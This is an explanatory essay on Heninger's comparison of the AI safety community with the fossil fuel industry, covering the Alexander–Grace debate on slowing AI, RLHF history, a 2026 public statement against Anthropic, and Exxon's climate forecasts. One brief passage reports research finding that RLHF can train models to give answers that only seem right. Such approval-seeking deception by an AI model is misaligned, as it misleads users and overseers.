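# Heninger's comparison of the AI safety community with the fossil fuel industry

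## What Heninger argued, and the thought experiment he was answering

In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a short blog post published by AI Impacts on 6 May 2023, Jeffrey Heninger notes that many of the people who worry that AI could end in disaster share social circles with the people who build it. Environmentalists and oil companies mostly do not mix. Heninger argues that the two AI groups mix because they hope for the same future and expect to reach it through AI, whereas most environmentalists do not see fossil fuels as the way to the future they want.

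The tool is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, while safety research aims to keep them from causing serious harm, including loss of human control. Much safety research concerns alignment, the problem of giving an AI system goals that fit human values. Heninger calls safety and capabilities researchers, taken as one social group, the "Broader AI Community".

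Heninger was close to the AI safety community when he wrote the comparison. In 2023 he was on the full-time staff of AI Impacts, which now lists him among its past contributors. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded the project in 2014 to research questions about the future of AI that bear on present decisions. It is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. According to the AI Impacts quarterly newsletter (2023), in spring 2023 Heninger also compiled safety researchers' numerical estimates of AI risk, and argued in another post that AI systems still relied too heavily on human-supported infrastructure to wipe out humanity without endangering themselves.

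### Alexander's fossil fuel community

Heninger took both his title and his puzzle from Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, an essay of 8 August 2022, Alexander asks readers to imagine that oil companies and environmental activists all belong to one "fossil fuel community". Exxon and Shell do "fossil fuel capabilities", and Greenpeace and the Sierra Club do "fossil fuel safety". They all go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. AI safety already works like this, Alexander writes: two of its biggest teams were then at DeepMind and OpenAI, which he counted as the two biggest capabilities companies. (Exxon is only a stand-in here. Alexander's comparison of OpenAI with ExxonMobil, from 2023, is a separate argument, and Heninger does not mention Exxon at all.)

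The arrangement would make sense if building AI and aligning it were complementary jobs, like building airplanes and keeping them from crashing. But many people in AI safety believe that unaligned AI could end the world, that nobody yet knows how to align it, and that the best chance is to delay superintelligence until somebody does. Given those beliefs, helping to advance AI seems to work against that plan, so Alexander asks why they don't copy the environmentalists. He suggests being a little cold toward friends who go into capabilities research and agitating for regulation, even clumsy regulation of the kind that held back genetically modified crops in the EU and nuclear power in the US, but he rules out anything violent or illegal. Readers of his posts on AI safety ask him about this more than about anything else.

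Part of his answer is that people worried about safety helped start the leading companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote his 2007 doctoral thesis on superintelligence. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, has talked about pausing when superintelligence is near so that the world's best mathematicians can study the systems and perhaps prove what their limits are. Alexander guesses that DeepMind hoped to gather the talent in one place under careful leaders, who could then check their work without racing anyone.

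That rationale cannot apply to OpenAI, whose creation probably started a race against DeepMind. The press introduced OpenAI as Elon Musk's company for making sure AI does not destroy the world, and Alexander admits he has not fully worked out what the founders were thinking. Sam Altman, a co-founder and the chief executive, gave an explanation that mentioned asteroids. Against this, Alexander cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of a 0.0001% chance per century of an extinction-level asteroid impact and a 10% chance of extinction from building AI too fast. He suggests the argument works better if "asteroids" stands for engineered plagues or nuclear war.

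Anthropic is the clearest of his cases. A group of OpenAI's safety researchers left to found it as an even more safety-conscious company, and it raised $580 million. According to Alexander, most of that money came from rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping movements in which concern about AI is common. Safety advocates were therefore founding AI companies and leading the investment in them, as well as declining to fight them.

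Alexander's next reason is the race dynamic, in which competition to reach AGI first leaves developers little time for safety. A public shaming campaign would do the most damage to the companies most responsive to shame, which in 2022 meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, firms that cared less, such as Facebook, would take the lead. Alexander illustrates the choice as OpenAI getting superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook getting it in 2044. He admits that he made these numbers up, and that if the dates were 2030 and 2060 instead, the thirty extra years might transform alignment research enough that even sceptics would pay attention. His argument therefore depends on the assumption that the careful firms have a short lead.

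Regulation could in principle slow every firm at once, and Alexander considers several approaches: a coalition with labour unions, privacy advocates and conservatives hostile to technology; a rule that only three big companies may research AI, and only slowly; limits on the use of training data; and government-backed safety standards. He sees China as the biggest obstacle, because US rules do not bind it and it treats leadership in AI as a matter of national security. He therefore adds a third date to his list, 2048, for a Chinese superintelligence. A treaty with China sounds very hard to him, but when he says so to people who work on AI policy, they ask whether it is harder than the technical problem of alignment, and he concedes that they have a point.

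The remaining reasons concern what safety researchers would lose. AI companies fund their safety teams well and give them access to the latest models, and Alexander thinks these teams do good work. Open hostility might end that support. The field also needs recruits, and most potential recruits are students, academics and open-source programmers who like AI research and who were, in 2022, neutral or friendly toward safety. They could come to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists, as a faction out to destroy their way of life. Friendly companies might also agree to stopgaps, such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results. Given all this, he calls the case for turning on the companies "pretty slim".

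### Grace's reply

Katja Grace of AI Impacts gave the fullest answer to these reasons in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published in December 2022. She condenses Alexander's case to three worries, all of which she doubts: losing an arms race, the difficulty of coordinating the whole world, and "defecting" against friends in capabilities research.

On the arms race she uses some simple game theory. Two players each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Grace then changes the game so that building destroys everything, at a cost of ten units to each player, and finally so that it does so half the time. The payoffs to one player are these:

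| Game | Neither builds | Only you build | Only your rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arms race | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| Building always destroys everything | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| Building destroys everything half the time | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

In the ordinary race, building is better whatever the rival does. If building means certain ruin, holding back is always better, so a rival's project is no reason to start one's own. In the half-and-half game, the best move is to copy the rival, and two players who can talk to each other have good reason to agree to hold back. With these payoffs, the game remains an ordinary arms race only while the chance of destruction is below 45%, and above 90% nobody should build. The units are invented, as Grace says, and human extinction is surely worse than ten times the cost of the research. The exercise does show that "we are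 in a race, so we must run" needs numbers to support it, above all the chance that building ends in ruin. Alexander quotes one such number, Ord's 10%, but applies it only to Altman's asteroid argument, not to the race.

In a more elaborate model of hers, unaligned AGI carries only a 7% chance of doom, plus a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts everything into capabilities, and half the value of one's own safety work carries over to the rival's system. Surprisingly, the best response is still to put everything into safety and give up any chance of being first, because bringing the likely winner halfway to full safety is worth more than the lost chance of winning.

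Grace also objects to the word "defecting". Many AI researchers believe the risk is real, and the median respondent in surveys of the field put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10%. She argues that asking for caution is a way of cooperating with those researchers, and that it doesn't violate any researcher's rights, because no researcher has a moral right to endanger the world. Companies might still retaliate, but she says this is a practical worry, and that people should call it "we might get punished" rather than treat it as a matter of betrayal. She also asks who "we" refers to in these discussions. Even if safety researchers can't risk opposing the companies, many people outside the field have a stake in the outcome and no friendships to lose.

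On the difficulty of coordination, she points to valuable technologies, such as human cloning, that many countries have held back without a world government. She guesses that some efforts to slow AI are a good idea, and claims with more confidence only that the field has dismissed them without much thought.

Alexander doubted that he and Grace disagreed. On 18 September 2022, three months before her essay appeared, he linked to an interview with Michaël Trazzi in which she had tried out her objections. He said he was not sure she was "actually contra me", because he had meant *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* as an overview of different opinions. He was blunter on 20 March 2023, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 268*, where he asked people to stop citing him as an authority against slowing AI. "I'm not against it," he wrote; he had only tried to explain the state of the discussion. Readers could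 understandably miss this, because the original essay firmly favors keeping the alliance. But given his clarifications, its list of reasons is best read as a report of what people in AI safety were telling one another in 2022, and Grace's reply as an argument with the field more than with Alexander.

### The shared belief

Alexander's reasons are about history and strategy: who founded which company, and what a fight would cost. Heninger, whom Grace thanks among the many people who discussed her essay with her, accepts that Alexander has explained part of the matter and adds a reason of another kind, about what the two groups believe. He does not number his steps. In order, they run roughly like this:

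1. Safety researchers and capabilities researchers both believe that humanity's long-term goal should be a technological utopia, and that AGI is the most useful tool for building it. Their main disagreement is over how hard it will be to align AGI with human values.
2. The matching belief about energy is that society should aim, in the short to medium term, for abundant energy, and that fossil fuels are the most useful tools for getting it.
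3. Fossil fuel companies hold the energy belief. Most environmentalists reject it, because they reject either the goal or the tool.
4. Some environmentalists do accept that fossil fuels will stay important, and try to make them less harmful. It would be fair to count these people as members of a "Broader Fossil Fuel Community".
5. Safety researchers are like these environmentalists, since they accept the central place of AI in the future and try to make it less dangerous.
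6. It is therefore unsurprising that safety and capabilities researchers form one community, while most environmentalists and fossil fuel companies do not.

The conclusion also assumes, though Heninger doesn't say so, that people who agree about a goal and the tool for reaching it tend to associate with each other. He offers little evidence for the shared belief. He cites two essays as statements of the utopian vision, including one by Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger whose title calls superintelligent AI "necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient". Otherwise he relies on his own familiarity with the field, and remarks that safety researchers' futurism seems, if anything, the more extreme.

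The third and fourth steps depend on dividing environmentalists into three kinds. Degrowth environmentalists reject the goal of abundant energy and want less economic activity overall. Heninger calls them a major force in the movement, but doubts that most of them recognise how much human suffering their programme implies. Alternative energy environmentalists want abundant energy, but not from fossil fuels. He includes advocates of renewables and nuclear power in this group, along with people developing fusion and deep geothermal energy, and thinks it is the most influential of the three. Clean fossil fuel environmentalists work on scrubbing sulfur from coal emissions, making pipelines less likely to spill, replacing coal with natural gas, and capturing carbon at the plants that emit it. Heninger would not be surprised to find them at the fossil fuel industry's parties, or to hear that someone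 who had worked on pipeline safety later founded a fracking company.

The post drew few direct replies, and those were about degrowth. A reader of the AI Impacts blog objected that most degrowth researchers are acutely aware of the consequences of shrinking the economy. On LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety, *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* drew a single comment, from a reader who agreed with Heninger and called AGI "essentially a trap". This reader argued that the world now depends so heavily on energy that degrowth would kill billions, but that in 2023 it was much nearer to the start of AI's equivalent of the industrial revolution. At that stage, the reader thought, the world could tolerate going slowly, or even the AI counterpart of degrowth, whatever that might be.

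Heninger says that if safety researchers are grouped with the clean fossil fuel environmentalists, the shared community is unsurprising. Nor is it surprising, on this view, that safety work often advances capabilities, since safety researchers are trying to improve a technology they think important, or that they regularly join or start AI companies. His fracking founder closely resembles the OpenAI safety researchers in Alexander's history who left to set up Anthropic.

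Heninger argues that no part of this belief is obvious to people outside the Broader AI Community, and he breaks it into four questions on which reasonable people differ. Should humanity have long-term goals? Should those goals be utopian? Are the problems on the way to a glorious future mostly technological or mostly social? Is AGI the best way to get there? He says safety and capabilities researchers tend to give the same answers, while answers vary more in other intellectual communities and among the general public. In a footnote, he answers yes to the first question, yes with caution to the second, and no to the fourth. His answer to the third is mixed, since both kinds of problem seem important to him. He adds that there are good arguments for "no" on each question.

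That position is the AI counterpart of alternative energy environmentalism. Heninger ends by asking for more people to take it, caring about long-term progress and working toward it while refusing to accept that AGI is inevitable whatever the risk to humanity's survival. For each thing a glorious future might contain, such as space colonisation, abundant energy, longer lives or an end to disease, he wants them to ask whether it is better to build AGI and have it solve the problem or to work on the problem directly. He notes that "better" can mean easier or less likely to end in catastrophe.

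## Does a shared belief explain the ties between safety researchers and AI companies?

Heninger's explanation depends on what safety researchers and developers both believe, but he moves between three different beliefs. He says both groups believe that AGI is the most useful tool for building a good future. When he compares safety researchers with clean fossil fuel environmentalists, he gives another reason, that the researchers think AI is "the most important thing about the future", perhaps even more than developers do. At the end of the AI Impacts post, he asks for people who refuse to accept that AGI is inevitable, which suggests that the others do accept it. The three beliefs, for short, are that AGI is the *best tool*, that it *matters most*, and that it is *coming anyway*.

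A person can hold any one of these beliefs without the others. For example, many people in the 1940s thought nuclear weapons would shape the century but wished nobody would build them.

Heninger's fossil fuel comparison blurs the difference between expecting a technology to be important and thinking it is the best tool. His clean fossil fuel environmentalists share only the forecast that fossil fuels will stay important. Someone could make that forecast and still wish the world ran on solar power. A safety researcher who resembles these environmentalists therefore need not think that AGI is the best tool for anything.

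### Four imagined researchers

Suppose four safety researchers agree that AGI matters more than anything else and that building it has a 10% chance of ending in disaster, but differ on the other two beliefs.

| Researcher | Best tool? | Coming anyway? | Nearest kind of environmentalist | What the researcher wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Yes | Yes | Clean fossil fuel | Safe AGI |
| Tom | No | Yes | Clean fossil fuel | No AGI, though he doesn't expect to get his wish |
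| Mei | Yes | No | None of Heninger's three | AGI later, once somebody knows how to align it |
| Omar | No | No | Alternative energy | No AGI, and direct work on disease, energy and so on |

Priya fits Heninger's account completely. Tom may sit next to Priya at work and go to the same parties, but he would rather see AGI stopped. Mei shares the belief that is supposed to bind the community, but she wants the companies to stop for now, so she has good reason to campaign against them.

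Whether someone who fears AGI should work for an AI company can depend on how likely they think AGI is to be built anyway. Suppose Tom and Omar both want to avoid disaster, see no upside in AGI, and are offered jobs on an AI company's safety team. Taking the job would cut the chance that AGI goes wrong from 10% to 9.5%, but would also help the company, making it two percentage points more likely that anyone builds AGI at all. Tom thinks the chance of AGI without his help is 95%, so he accepts, because that lowers the risk of disaster from 9.5% (0.95 × 0.10) to about 9.2% (0.97 × 0.095). Omar puts the chance of AGI at 20%, so he declines, because accepting would raise the risk from 2.0% (0.20 × 0.10) to about 2.1% (0.22 × 0.095). Accepting lowers the risk only if the chance of AGI without the person's help is above 38%. These numbers are invented, and the effects are much too large for one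 person's career, but the break-even point depends mostly on the ratio between the two effects.

Anthropic explains its existence with reasoning close to Tom's. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, rejects the premise that powerful AI is inevitable. In a LessWrong exchange in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, he answered "Nope" to the line that AGI is coming "whether you like it or not".

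Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most awkward case for Heninger. He wants the companies to stop, but he co-wrote one of the few documents that Heninger offers as evidence of the shared belief. It is one of the two essays that Heninger cites for the utopian vision. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, calls for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, which is roughly Mei's position.

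### Other explanations for the ties

Alexander's reasons for the alliance in 2022 included funding, access to models and the fear of a race. Friendship and ordinary employment are other possible reasons. All of these could apply at once, but each would leave somewhat different evidence.

| If the ties come from... | They should be strongest among... | They should weaken when... |
|---|---|---|
| A shared belief in AGI as the best tool | Believers, including those with nothing to gain | People lose the belief |
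| Jobs and funding | People whom the companies or their investors pay | The money stops |
| Access to models | Researchers who run experiments on the newest systems | Outsiders can get models that are good enough |
| Friendship | People with a shared history, whatever they now think | Friends fall out |
| Fear of a race | Supporters of whichever company looks most careful | That company stops looking careful, or a joint slowdown becomes possible |

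The best evidence that ideas came before jobs is the history of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points to a 62-page record of a conversation in October 2013 in which Amodei, Yudkowsky and others debated strategy on superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist yet, and Amodei did not work in tech, so a salary from an AI company cannot explain his interest. But the conversation is evidence of a concern with risk, which supports *matters most* rather than *best tool*. Amodei also already knew the people who would become the field's leading pessimists, so the record fits friendship about as well as belief.

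Fear of a race also appears early. In July 2017, when OpenAI's safety team consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano, Amodei told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that an arms race might lead companies to neglect safety. He hoped they would cooperate instead. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed to OpenAI's executives a coalition of AI labs that might eventually work with an international body. Alexander quotes Hedley's recollection in the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, the company's president, kept asking how to raise more money and how to win. Alexander describes years of office politics between factions around Amodei and Brockman. The two men presumably agreed that AGI was a very useful tool, but their factions split despite this shared belief.

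The ties could also influence the beliefs. People who think AGI is a bad idea are less likely to apply for jobs at AI companies. Those who do join work with colleagues who think it is a good idea, and they hold shares that gain value if the company succeeds. Either process would produce a workforce that agrees about AGI, even if agreement had nothing to do with how the ties began. Alexander argues that people inside the companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people who have left or never worked there. If that is right, employment has had little effect on beliefs about danger. It could still affect beliefs about whether AGI is desirable, which his evidence doesn't cover. Separating selection from influence would require surveying the same researchers before and after they join.

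Money gives people a reason to stay quiet. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic and, Alexander says, probably gave up millions as well. Coxon accused both companies of focusing more on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety, Fortune (2026) reported. The two departures show that money does not keep everyone at these companies, but they are weaker evidence about the people who stayed, who may agree with the company, need the income, or think they can do more good inside.

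Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has criticised the company but stayed. After Coxon left, Hubinger said that Anthropic was trying its best but was not clearly on track to solve alignment, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. Hubinger considered current models low risk but worried about later systems that might improve themselves repeatedly. A researcher with those views could want to stay without much enthusiasm for AGI, either to keep access to the models or to prevent a less careful company from taking the lead.

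Funding creates ties to AI companies even for researchers who never work at one. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest donors to independent AI safety work, both invested in Anthropic's first round in 2021, which Tallinn led. Their early stakes became far more valuable by November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public. *AISN #86*, from the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reports that the company raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A safety group might reasonably hesitate to attack a company whose success pays for its grants. It is hard to know how often this happens, because hesitation leaves little public record.

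### Who wants AGI?

Heninger cites no survey for the claim that safety and capabilities researchers agree about AGI. Surveys of researchers, such as the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, tend to ask how likely disaster is, and a person's answer doesn't show whether they want the technology.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, ran a more relevant survey for its report, *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (2025). It surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. About 70% opposed a halt to AGI research that would last until AGI can be fully controlled. But 77% gave priority to AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and only 23% to the direct pursuit of AGI. These results narrow Heninger's claim. The belief that AGI is the best tool for building the future may be common at the leading companies,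 but most AI researchers don't seem to share it.

The public is much more reluctant. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. The institute has a stake in the result, and the 64% combines people who want to wait with people who want to stop for good. Still, the gap between 64% and 5% is too wide for wording alone to explain, and it supports Heninger's view that outsiders do not take the value of AGI for granted.

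I expect that some safety researchers resemble Priya, some Tom and some Mei, but to find out, we would have to survey them about each of the three beliefs separately.

### Does safety work advance capabilities?

Heninger thinks the shared belief also explains why safety work often makes AI more powerful. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way to train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Christiano, Amodei, Shane Legg and three colleagues introduced the modern version in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind.

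Many goals are hard to write down as a formula, so in their method a person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. If it assigns the clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂). The researchers then train the system to earn as much predicted reward as possible. Without a written formula for a backflip, a simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

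OpenAI later applied the method to language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same approach, which made a safety team's technique part of one of the industry's most successful products.

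Safety researchers disagree about whether this was a mistake. Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). The aim was to get the simplest alignment method working so that researchers could move on to methods for tasks too hard for people to judge. Christiano thought the work had a fairly small effect on the pace of AI, because cruder techniques could have made models nearly as useful, and because holding back would have led people to underestimate the models and made a later jump more abrupt. The opposing argument is more about money and attention than technique. If RLHF made ChatGPT pleasant enough for the public to use, it helped bring in the investment and competitors that followed, and even a year or two of delay might have been valuable.

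Later research has somewhat weakened the case that RLHF helped safety. Casper, Davies and colleagues argued in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that some of RLHF's flaws cannot be fixed within the method. People make mistakes when they judge difficult work, and a system trained to win their approval can learn to give answers that only seem right. Much of the progress in reasoning since 2024 has come from training on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer without human preferences. That fits Christiano's view that RLHF was not indispensable, though it doesn't show how much sooner the investment came because of ChatGPT.

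The overlap extends beyond RLHF. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, compared models' scores on safety tests with a general measure of their capabilities. Scores on several popular safety tests rose closely with capabilities, so a company could improve them just by building a more capable model. Other tests, such as those for flattering the user or for knowledge useful in making weapons, did not follow that pattern. Researchers can therefore separate safety work from capabilities work to some extent. The Center for AI Safety's policy, according to its *CAIS AI Safety Research*, is to avoid research that makes a model safer by improving its general capabilities.

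So I don't think RLHF is strong evidence for Heninger's explanation. Tom could have invented it. A company has commercial reasons to adopt safety techniques that also improve the product, and it would adopt them even if everyone on its safety team wished AGI were impossible.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public attack on Anthropic, tested these ties when it appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for self-serving rules. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

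The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, led the effort, according to its newsletter. Six days earlier, its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) had said that the organisation "joined" a coalition. Frank's *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (2026) reports about 430 signers on the evening of 19 November, and by 24 November there were more than 1,000.

Soares and Samin signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who as "Beff Jezos" founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Phil Aroneanu, both co-founders of 350.org, also signed, which puts environmentalists on the same list as AI safety researchers. "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything," Hendrycks said, as quoted in Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026).

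Soares and Verdon are the important pair for Heninger's explanation. Both expect enormous benefits from advanced AI if it goes well, but they have been on opposite sides of the argument over slowing it down. Their shared belief did not make them allies or make either of them loyal to Anthropic. In this case, distrust of the company brought them together.

The philosopher Émile Torres makes a similar but more hostile argument than Heninger's, claiming that a common ideology lies behind both the fear of AI and the rush to build it. Torres is a critic of what they call "TESCREAL", an acronym for a bundle of movements that includes rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* grants that the concept is most useful for drawing attention to the philosophy behind many conversations in Silicon Valley. But Soares, Verdon and Anthropic's founders are all supposed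 to share this ideology, so it predicts very little about who will side with whom.

The list fits the jobs explanation better. Of the roughly ninety signers named on the site, none lists a current job at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and one, Gretchen Krueger, is listed as a former OpenAI researcher. This is what we would expect if employment keeps people from speaking, though employees may also disagree with the statement, and the organisers chose which names to display. The evidence on donors gives less support to a simple explanation based on money. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the Future of Life Institute, both signed, even though Tallinn co-founded the institute with them and was Anthropic's first lead investor.

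Fear of a race explains the timing fairly well. Alexander's 2022 case for leaving the companies alone assumed that the leading ones were unusually careful. The Center for AI Safety now disputes that assumption. Constantin reports that one of its charges is that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause when it revised its safety policy in February 2026. If people tolerated Anthropic because it seemed the safest company in the race, they had less reason to do so once they stopped believing that.

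Some critics were never part of the alliance. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic has always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm present chatbots do. Khlaaf disagrees with *matters most*. That belief seems to me a better guide than *best tool* to who belongs to Heninger's community, because Soares and Hubinger disagree about whether to work for Anthropic, but both think the fate of the world may depend on what AGI does.

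Anthropic had answered similar criticism before the statement appeared. In September, after Coxon's resignation, a spokesperson told City AM (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*) that the company had some of the industry's strongest safeguards and had always been open about the risks. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Amodei defended the company's strategy in October as a "race to the top", in which building AI responsibly at the frontier raises standards elsewhere. This defence works only if AGI is coming anyway, whether or not AGI is the best tool for anything.

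Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and often criticises Anthropic, takes a position between the two sides. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he allows that a company can be the best available and still fall short of what is needed. On this view, Anthropic looks good if alignment is difficult but solvable with its methods, and the outlook is grim for everyone if alignment is much harder than that. Heninger was right that the community's main disagreement was over how difficult alignment is, and by late 2026 this disagreement was enough to split the community.

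## What Exxon knew, and whether AI companies are like it

Heninger's comparison is about the beliefs of people who worry about AI. The better-known comparison with Exxon is about whether AI companies are handling a known danger the way Exxon handled climate change. People often confuse the two, partly because they use the second to argue about the first. For example, after Alexander compared OpenAI with ExxonMobil in 2023, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied in a forum thread, Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* (2023), that effective altruists might have to set aside their close ties to the AI industry and treat the companies as the danger. But whether a company misleads the public is a separate question from whether its critics share its hopes.

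### Exxon's forecasts

In 2015 journalists discovered that Exxon scientists had been warning their executives about global warming since at least 1977. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested how accurate those warnings were in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists for temperature forecasts that also gave the carbon dioxide levels (or similar inputs) they were based on. They found 16 projections in seven internal memos and five published papers, dated from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academics, and had taken the other four from outside research.

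Supran and colleagues compared the warming per decade in each projection with later observations. They also compared warming relative to the change in radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate system. This second measure avoids penalising a forecast because its makers misjudged future emissions. A projection counted as consistent with the observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them included zero.

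Ten of the 16 projections passed on the first measure and 12 on the second. Some projections were high and low variants of a single forecast, and when the researchers grouped these together, 10 of 12 passed on the first measure. The headline range of 63–83% comes from the first measure, without and with this grouping. Wide error bars make the test easier to pass, so it somewhat favors vague forecasts.

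The skill score is a better guide to accuracy. It compares a projection's error with the error of someone who assumed that temperatures would not change at all:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of a "no change" forecast)

A perfect projection scores 100%, and one that is worse than assuming no change scores below zero. If the world warmed by 0.20°C per decade and a scientist had predicted 0.15°C, the error would be a quarter of the error from assuming no change, so the score would be 75%. For warming over time, Exxon's own models averaged 72 ± 6%, and all 16 projections averaged 67 ± 7%. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%, depending on the scenario. Academic and government models of the period averaged 69%, so Exxon's scientists knew about as much as anyone did.

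In public, however, Exxon emphasised scientific uncertainty. A company memo from 1988 set out this strategy, and executives were still following it in the 2010s.

| Subject | What company scientists had found | What the company told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Human influence | None of their projections allowed for zero human-caused warming | Science could not confirm that fossil fuels had caused significant warming (2000) |
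| A coming ice age | Warming would overwhelm any natural cooling (1977) | People in the 1970s had worried about global cooling (2001) |
| Detecting the human effect | It would show up around 2000, give or take five years (1979–1985) | Uncertainty still limited any objective measure of the human role (2004) |
| Carbon dioxide at 600 rather than 450 parts per million | About 1.3°C more warming (1982) | The models were not good enough to tell (2015) |

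ExxonMobil rejects the accusation. A spokesman, Todd Spitler, told reporters in January 2023 that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. The company has also pointed to a 2019 ruling in which a New York judge cleared it of defrauding investors, but that case was about how it accounted for the future cost of climate rules, not its statements on climate science. It had criticised earlier work by Supran and Oreskes for treating Exxon and Mobil as one company, when they were separate until 1999. The criticism is fair for some older advertisements, but every public statement in the table dates from after the merger. Supran and Oreskes are not neutral either, since both have given expert input to lawsuits against the industry and supported campaigns for divestment from fossil fuels. Still, other researchers can check their figures against public temperature records.

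Exxon concealed only some of its climate research. It marked its 1982 briefing as proprietary, but its scientists published other forecasts in the open literature, including the most accurate one, from 1985. Its worse offence was telling the public things that its own research contradicted.

### One company or a whole industry?

Other companies and industry groups also knew that their products might warm the planet. According to the historical work that Supran and colleagues cite, the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's main trade association, had known since at least the 1950s, and the coal industry since at least the 1960s. Electric utilities, Total, General Motors and Ford knew by the 1970s, and Shell by the 1980s. Supran and colleagues chose ExxonMobil partly because its research programme is well documented and its archive holds the largest public collection of forecasts.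 Some of Exxon's notoriety therefore comes from how much of its research is on record, and we cannot tell from their study how accurate Shell's or Total's forecasts were.

An industry can also handle a risk collectively. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch gives the classic case in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026). In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to ask for more evidence on smoking rather than attack the existing evidence directly. When companies act together, a careful statement from one chief executive is weak evidence of what the industry is doing. In AI, too, lobbyists and political funds matter as well as founders' essays.

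### Alexander's imagined pledge

OpenAI published "Planning for AGI and Beyond" in February 2023. Alexander (2023) responds in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* by asking readers to imagine a statement from ExxonMobil. In it, the company says it has listened to the world's top environmentalists and firmly commits to doing everything they ask once climate change starts to be a real threat. An environmentalist would be pleased at first, but would then wonder whether there is a single moment when climate change becomes a threat, whether that moment is still in the future, whether the company will keep pumping oil until then, and whether its interests will lead it to keep concluding that the moment hasn't come.

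Alexander found OpenAI's version more believable than ExxonMobil's would be, because there is an obvious objection to the analogy. Warming does harm gradually, so 1°C is worse than 0.5°C and 1.5°C is worse still, whereas AI might do little harm until it crosses some threshold. If so, a company could argue that GPT-3 hurt nobody and that it can build chatbots now and worry later.

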